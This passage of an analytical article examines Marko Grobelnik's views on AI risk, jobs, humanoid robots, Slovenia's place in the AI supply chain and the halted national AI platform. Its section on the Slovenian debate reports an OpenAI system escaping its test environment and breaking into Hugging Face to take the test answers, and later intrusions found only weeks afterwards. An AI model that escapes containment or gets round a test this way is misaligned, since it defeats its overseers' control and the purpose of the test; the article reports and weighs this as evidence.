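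The English summary on his laboratory's news page, the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Architecture*, includes the wand and the self-improvement but leaves out that sentence. Anyone who reads only the summary would think he worries mainly about misuse.

The wand and the mechanism pose different dangers. A wand does what its holder wishes, so the remedy is to control who holds it and what for. A mechanism that slips out of people's hands may do harm even when everyone using it means well, so the rules have to apply to the companies that build it. According to Sternad, Grobelnik concluded that who uses AI, for what, and under which rules was crucial. This conclusion follows much better from the danger of the wand than from that of the mechanism. By the mechanism slipping out of people's hands, he may have meant only that people will delegate more and more work to machines, not that they will be unable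 to take it back.

Later that month Delo asked Grobelnik and Bratko how real the risk of losing control was. The Jožef Stefan Institute's summary of the article includes the question but neither man's answer. Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Global AI Race* describes the theme of his AIDEA podcast episode, "A World with Superintelligence, Robotization, and the Global AI Race", but doesn't report anything he said, so neither the description nor the episode's title shows whether he expects superintelligence, or when. The best evidence of his view is the Draga remarks, which are a few sentences from a panel discussion.

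### The Slovenian argument over the warnings

Delo asked its question after a summer of incidents. An OpenAI system escaped from its controlled environment during an internal test of its hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Ali lahko nadzorujemo napredno umetno inteligenco?*, Guid told Slovenian readers in August that the system had apparently concluded that the easiest way to pass the test was to find the answers and take them. He complained that people often ask when general AI will arrive but far too rarely ask whether anyone knows how to control it.

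On the same Saturday as the Draga panel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models' capabilities. He wrote that models had become capable of improving themselves and that development could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, and Altman said OpenAI might also accept outside oversight of its safety work, according to Mladina's *»Upočasniti moramo tempo«* (2026), a news agency report. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives.

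Amodei and Grobelnik made nearly the same observation about self-improvement on the same day. Amodei concluded that companies should slow down, which Grobelnik neither supported nor opposed in his quoted remarks.

In *Prazne obljube pogube* (Mladina, 2026), the weekly's own commentator, Gregor Kocijančič, argues that the new warnings recycle worn-out phrases, that the tech bosses' calls for a slowdown don't come from altruism, and that panic about the end of the world distracts from the harm AI already does, such as environmental damage and mass cognitive decline. He compares Coxon with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google three years earlier to give similar warnings. He writes that AI models only recognise patterns and predict the next word, so it is hard to imagine how they would destroy the world.

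He is right that the warnings aren't new. In *Zlorabe na spletu so večja grožnja*, Bratko had already explained an earlier open letter in which scientists feared they would one day wonder how AI had escaped their control. But repetition doesn't make a warning false, and the evidence on motives is mixed. A slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both applied in June to sell shares to the public. Yet Altman said he would put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, citing safety, and Coxon gave up his job. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who has no AI company to protect, also warned of an existential threat, according to Mladina's *Umetna inteligenca kot grožnja človeštvu* (2026). His warning isn't fully independent of the industry's, however, since he said he shared the concern of industry experts.

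The opposite mistake is to believe the warnings because of who gives them. Gorenjski glas' *UI, črni scenarij* (2026) argues that people should take them seriously because credible experts are among those making them. But credible experts disagree, and their judgments can quickly become outdated. In 2023 Bratko told Kapitanovič that ChatGPT was a splendid façade with no real content, that more data would not help it much, and that it was unrealistic to expect it to develop larger useful programs by itself. In the same interview, his colleague Matjaž Gams expected the trend to lead to superintelligence and advised waiting a few years before criticising. Gams has turned out to be closer to the truth, at least on programming.

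By October 2026 Bratko was making a more useful argument, telling a conference at the Jožef Stefan Institute that people can judge a machine's understanding as they judge a person's, by its answers and conduct. What matters for control is whether the system responds as someone who understood the task would, as Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026) reported. By that standard, Kocijančič's point about predicting the next word is irrelevant, because a system that breaks into another company's servers is a control problem whether or not it understands anything.

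Bratko also wants AI systems to justify their answers, so that people can weigh the arguments as they would an expert's. Grobelnik likewise lists the lack of explanations as a danger, but the two differ, at least implicitly, on how much explanations can help. Bratko assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, while Grobelnik predicts in his table that systems will produce findings beyond what any listener knows. Neither addresses, in these remarks, the problem that a system can give a persuasive justification that isn't the real reason for its answer.

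In practice, Grobelnik doesn't accept Kocijančič's choice between present and future harm. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, he told the news site Siol that deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people) and information attacks were unprecedented threats to democracy. Regulators can require a bank to explain its scores and an AI company to secure its tests. These efforts compete for political attention, but there is little sign that either prevents the other.

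So the real disagreement is over whether people's ability to supervise AI is keeping up with what AI can do. The Hugging Face break-in suggests it isn't, because a test environment is meant to contain the system being tested. Later disclosures are worse in one respect, because OpenAI admitted to further intrusions by its systems that summer that it had learned of only weeks afterwards, too late to intervene, according to Monitor's *Čedalje več napadov avtonomnih sistemov umetne inteligence* (2026). But the system in the Hugging Face break-in was trying to get the answers to a test its developers had set, which is very different from Coxon's fear that AI will kill everyone. The incidents are good evidence for Grobelnik's concerns about speed, scale and autonomous decisions, but much weaker evidence that people are about to lose control permanently.

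## His views on jobs, robots and access to AI

An AI system can also hurt people while doing exactly what its owner wants. In his 2020 interview with GOV.SI, Grobelnik gave the example of fruit-picking robots, which he had once lectured on at Slovenia's Chamber of Agriculture. He said they would cut farmers' costs and spare them "problematic relationships", presumably with their workers, but would leave several people without money. He said some jobs would certainly become redundant and "sooner or later a new social contract will be needed", or the distribution of wealth would cause problems.

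By 2026 he was talking about work in general. When he and three other experts described what Slovenia might look like in 2061, he warned that "work is decoupling from earnings". According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, he thinks it will be a massive challenge to redefine how people make a living when machines do the labour.

### The argument about work

Together, the two statements suggest an argument along these lines:

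1. A machine does a job more cheaply than a person, so the employer buys the machine.
2. The employer and the machine's maker gain, and the worker loses a wage.
3. This happens in so many jobs that people who lose one can't find another that pays as well.
4. Most people live on wages, so the economy can produce more than ever while many of them can't afford what it produces.
5. Society therefore needs another way to share out income.

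Grobelnik himself discusses the robot, the lost incomes and the social contract. He doesn't defend the most disputed claim, that displaced workers won't find other jobs. Farming is the obvious counterexample, because machines took over most farm work in Europe long ago and later generations found other jobs. This time will be different only if AI can also do the new jobs. That is more plausible for AI than it was for tractors, because one model can draft contracts, write software and plan deliveries.

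"Decoupling" could also mean either that labour's share of income falls or that production no longer needs workers. Suppose a worker produces €50,000 of value a year and earns €30,000, or 60% of it. In the first case, the same worker produces €100,000 with AI and earns €42,000. Labour's share falls to 42%, but the worker is better off and still has a job. In the second case, the machine produces the €100,000 alone and the worker earns nothing. A new social contract is urgent in the second case and much less so in the first.

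Labour's share of income and the hiring of office workers are sensible places to look for early signs of either, but both also change for reasons other than AI. Companies hire fewer office staff when borrowing is expensive, when they expect a recession or when they recruited too many people in the last boom. Labour's share falls whenever profits or rents grow faster than pay, whatever the cause. A better test would compare pay and hiring over several years in similar jobs that differ mainly in how much people use AI.

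The effect of AI on jobs isn't obvious, even where it clearly saves time. At an event in Ljubljana on 21 October 2026, Grobelnik's colleague Blaž Kažič presented a generative AI system that the Jožef Stefan Institute had built for Slovenian Sovereign Holding (SDH), which manages the state's stakes in companies. Preparing a report used to take a day and now takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The system has to give a source for every figure, and somebody still has to check its output. Kažič remarked that verifying takes more effort than generating, according to the institute. The technology doesn't determine whether SDH uses the time it saves to produce more reports or to employ fewer people.

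Grobelnik is vaguest about the remedy. In his quoted remarks, he doesn't say who would pay under the new social contract, or whether people would receive cash, public services, shorter working hours or a stake in the machines. The question of who pays is especially difficult for Slovenia. If a Slovenian orchard replaces its pickers with robots from abroad, the state loses the tax on the pickers' wages, and much of the profit goes to a company it can't easily tax. A large country with its own AI industry could tax those profits more easily.

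His practical advice is more conventional. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's summary, *Strategic Access to AI* (2025), he told the news site Siol.net in December 2025 that education and the labour market had to adapt to the technology's exponential growth, and he urged people to take up AI tools early. That is good advice if people who can use AI keep finding paid work, but it does little for them if machines do the work and people no longer earn money from it. Retraining could be right for the next ten years and redistribution by 2061, but he doesn't put dates on either.

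### Humanoid robots within five years

In *Krasni novi um* ("Brave New Mind"), a television series on AI that began on 29 September 2026, Grobelnik said that within about five years (around 2031) it would not be unusual to meet humanoid robots on the street.

This forecast would arguably come true if a few shops and hotels each sent a robot outside with an employee walking beside it. Expecting robots to run errands alone would be much bolder. The Jožef Stefan Institute says the company Hiproject already brings humanoid robots to Slovenian businesses, so the modest version looks fairly likely.

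Success in a factory is weak evidence for the bolder version. A company can clear the factory floor, repeat the same task all day and keep someone near the stop button, but a robot on a street has to deal with children, dogs, ice and roadworks. Small error rates also add up over a long task. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish an errand of 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Trial results should therefore include how long the robot worked without help and how often someone had to step in, as well as how many objects it moved correctly.

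At the SDH event, Grobelnik said that AI is growing exponentially and will continue to do so as long as at least some key parameters do. This is more of a conditional statement than a forecast, and it's unclear whether the key parameters include those that matter for a street robot, such as its price and how often it falls over.

The robot forecast also adds little to the argument about jobs, because a robot doesn't have to look like a person to take someone's job. A fruit-picking robot, for example, needs a camera and an arm, but not legs or a face. People could also meet humanoid robots on the street for years without any of them replacing a worker.

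### Eleven layers

In the same October talk, Grobelnik divided AI into eleven layers: rare earths, energy, GPUs (the processors that train and run most models), data centres, data, algorithms, models, the model environment, agents, applications and physical AI, which includes robots. He explained where Slovenia sits in this chain and said that applications are where value is added and money is made.

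That claim is doubtful for the industry as a whole, since Nvidia has become one of the world's most valuable companies by selling GPUs, several layers further down. It works better as advice to the Slovenian managers in the audience. A Slovenian company can't realistically compete with Nvidia, but it may know more than any American laboratory about how a Slovenian hospital or steelworks operates.

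Such a company depends on its model supplier, which can raise its prices, change the model or start selling the same application itself. So although applications are the easiest layer to enter, profits may be harder to keep there than in other layers. Grobelnik also has an interest in this area, since his company Quintelligence builds AI for commercial clients and the institute had built the system shown at the event.

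### Ideas or equipment?

In 2020, Grobelnik told Kongres Magazine that much of modern AI needed expensive computers, and that only the biggest and richest companies could compete in that area. He saw Slovenia's future in ideas that have "more to do with wits". In his interview with GOV.SI the same year, he said the country had about 200 AI researchers and up to 20 AI companies, and argued that the quality of ideas mattered more than the number of people.

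In later remarks, he gives more weight to equipment. Commenting on Nvidia's H200 chip, he held to his 2020 view that the AI race wasn't only about the fastest hardware, and that the advantage went to those who mastered the data and software running on it. But the Jožef Stefan Institute says his insights also point to a growing gap between those with access to high-end computing and those left behind. In the Siol.net interview, he called access to the best AI tools a strategic question, with the United States and China dominating the field.

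He has revised his earlier view more than reversed it. He never thought that Slovenia could outspend the largest companies, but in 2020 he thought a clever researcher could still look for problems that needed little computing power. He now seems to think that the researcher also needs someone else's expensive model, because cleverness still affects what people do with a model but is no longer a substitute for having one.

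According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, Grobelnik told Bloomberg Adria that Chinese chipmakers still lack many of the parts and tools they would need to do without foreign technology and match their American rivals. If China can't yet supply every layer of the technology itself, a country as small as Slovenia certainly can't. It can only choose whom to depend on, for what, and how easily it could switch.

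### The national AI platform

Slovenia's government tried to make that choice in November 2025, when Robert Golob, then prime minister, announced a tender for a national generative AI platform that would give everyone in the country free access to AI tools. He said in GOV.SI's *We want every Slovenian to have free access to artificial intelligence tools* that Slovenia was in talks with some of the world's largest providers and expected to reach an agreement with one of them within months. He promised that only the users would have access to their data and that providers couldn't train models on it.

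The licence would be renewable, and the government planned €10 million for it, with more if negotiations required it. A journalist objected that as many as 30% of AI answers were lies. According to GOV.SI's subtitles, Golob replied that people would be able to check answers against national data. Such checks might help with a question about Slovenian pensions, but not with most of what people ask a chatbot.

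Grobelnik supported the plan and stressed its strategic importance on *Ob osmih*, a podcast of the public broadcaster RTV Slovenija. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Slovenia to Launch National AI Platform* describes the platform as a way to develop technology in Slovene and preserve the local context. Grobelnik argued to Siol.net that it would make it easier for start-ups and researchers to begin work, in the humanities as well as in technology, and would offer them premium models instead of free, less reliable ones.

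He may also be the source of the plan's best-known slogan. Ara's *Free and publicly available artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes an expert who told national radio that using free tools was like turning up to a race in an average city car instead of a top racing car. The Catalan newspaper gives the expert's name as "Jozef Stefan", the nineteenth-century physicist the institute is named after. Grobelnik is the most likely candidate, but this is unconfirmed because the newspaper got the name wrong.

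The platform was due to open in the first half of 2026 but never did. On 18 August, under a new government, the ministry of education, science and youth announced that its minister, Borut Rončević, had stopped the tender. The ministry had discovered in July that it would be about €133 million short by the end of the year, and it put the platform's €10 million a year, less than a tenth of the shortfall, towards the gap. Rončević said that this was a matter of priorities and not a turn away from AI, according to Žurnal24's *Minister ustavil razpis*, a news agency report. Siol.net gave the same account of the savings in *Minister Rončević ustavil razpis*. Because the minister's stated reason was money, the halt is weak evidence of whether the platform was a good idea.

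### The case for and against it

Fairness is a good argument for the platform. People who can pay for better models get better help with their studies, paperwork and businesses, and a public licence would narrow that gap. A government also has more bargaining power over privacy than a pensioner or a three-person company, who can only accept the provider's terms. Ara reports that 88% of Slovenians aged 12 to 15 already use AI, as do 92% of secondary school students.

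The budget is too small for that ambition. Slovenia has about two million people, so €10 million comes to €5 per person per year. If an individual subscription costs €20 a month, the budget would cover about 42,000 people, or 2% of the population. To serve everyone, the government would have needed a very large discount, tight limits on use, or confidence that most people wouldn't use the service.

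Many people might indeed not have logged in. Charles University's *Statement concerning Chat GPT EDU* says the Prague university is wary of buying expensive subscriptions in bulk. When Palacký University in Olomouc bought licences for the translation program DeepL, some users hardly used them, while people without access tended to be very dissatisfied. Paying for actual use would avoid some of that waste. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers free access to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. This weakens the case for a state licence for scientists, although OpenAI chooses the institutions.

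The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. Ara reports that dozens of experts and organisations wrote to Golob that the plan endangered security and ran against national and European strategy, and that they wanted the money to go to a public, open-source AI instead. They had a point about strategy, since the national AI strategy to 2030, GOV.SI's *Nacionalna strategija za umetno inteligenco*, lists technological and linguistic sovereignty among its aims. The business journalist Blaz Abe told Ara that people in the sector didn't understand why the government favoured American companies over European ones, though he thought the idea could be worth copying if Slovenia carried it out well.

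Sašo Polanec, an economist who contributed to the 2061 forecasts alongside Grobelnik, said more generally that the real test would be learning to use AI independently without becoming entirely dependent on global technology companies. He wasn't talking about the platform, but his point applies to it. If schools and offices build their routines around one company's model, the government will be in a weak position when the licence comes up for renewal. The supplier's home country could also cut off access. Siol.net's *Se nad Evropo zbirajo nevarni črni oblaki?* describes American or Chinese limits on exporting the most advanced models as a major risk for Europe, and says there are already hints of them.

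GaMS, a Slovene language model, is an open alternative that anyone can use as a chatbot or download and adapt. Its developers trained it partly on texts that the public donated, and the company Better has adapted it to transcribe speech for hospital discharge summaries. The University of Ljubljana (2026) presents GaMS as a step towards less dependence on foreign corporations, but its developers built it on Google's open Gemma models. This is still safer than depending on a licence, because Google can't switch off a copy that a Slovenian hospital runs on its own computers. However, Gemma has never been Google's strongest model family, so GaMS doesn't give people access to the most capable AI.

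The two approaches therefore suit different jobs. A hospital handling patient records has good reason to prefer a model it controls, while a start-up testing an idea mostly needs the best model currently available. A smaller licence for schools and small companies would have given Grobelnik most of what he wanted, at much less risk than a promise to the whole country, if it were short enough to allow a change of supplier.

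Since the halt, Slovenia's public support has gone mainly to organisations. The Slovenian AI Factory (SLAIF) opened in February 2026 and will have a supercomputer available to industry for the first time, according to GOV.SI's *Prime Minister Golob attends the opening of the Slovenian AI Factory (SLAIF)* (2026). It offers researchers, companies and public bodies computing power, expertise and training, according to Primorske novice's *UP FAMNIT gostil Generalno skupščino SLAIF in Dan za gospodarstvo* (2026). It doesn't replace free premium chatbots for citizens. The new government's strategic council for AI and digitalisation first met in November. Its chairman, Marko Boris Andrijanič, expects a first package of measures in early March 2027, according to Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026).
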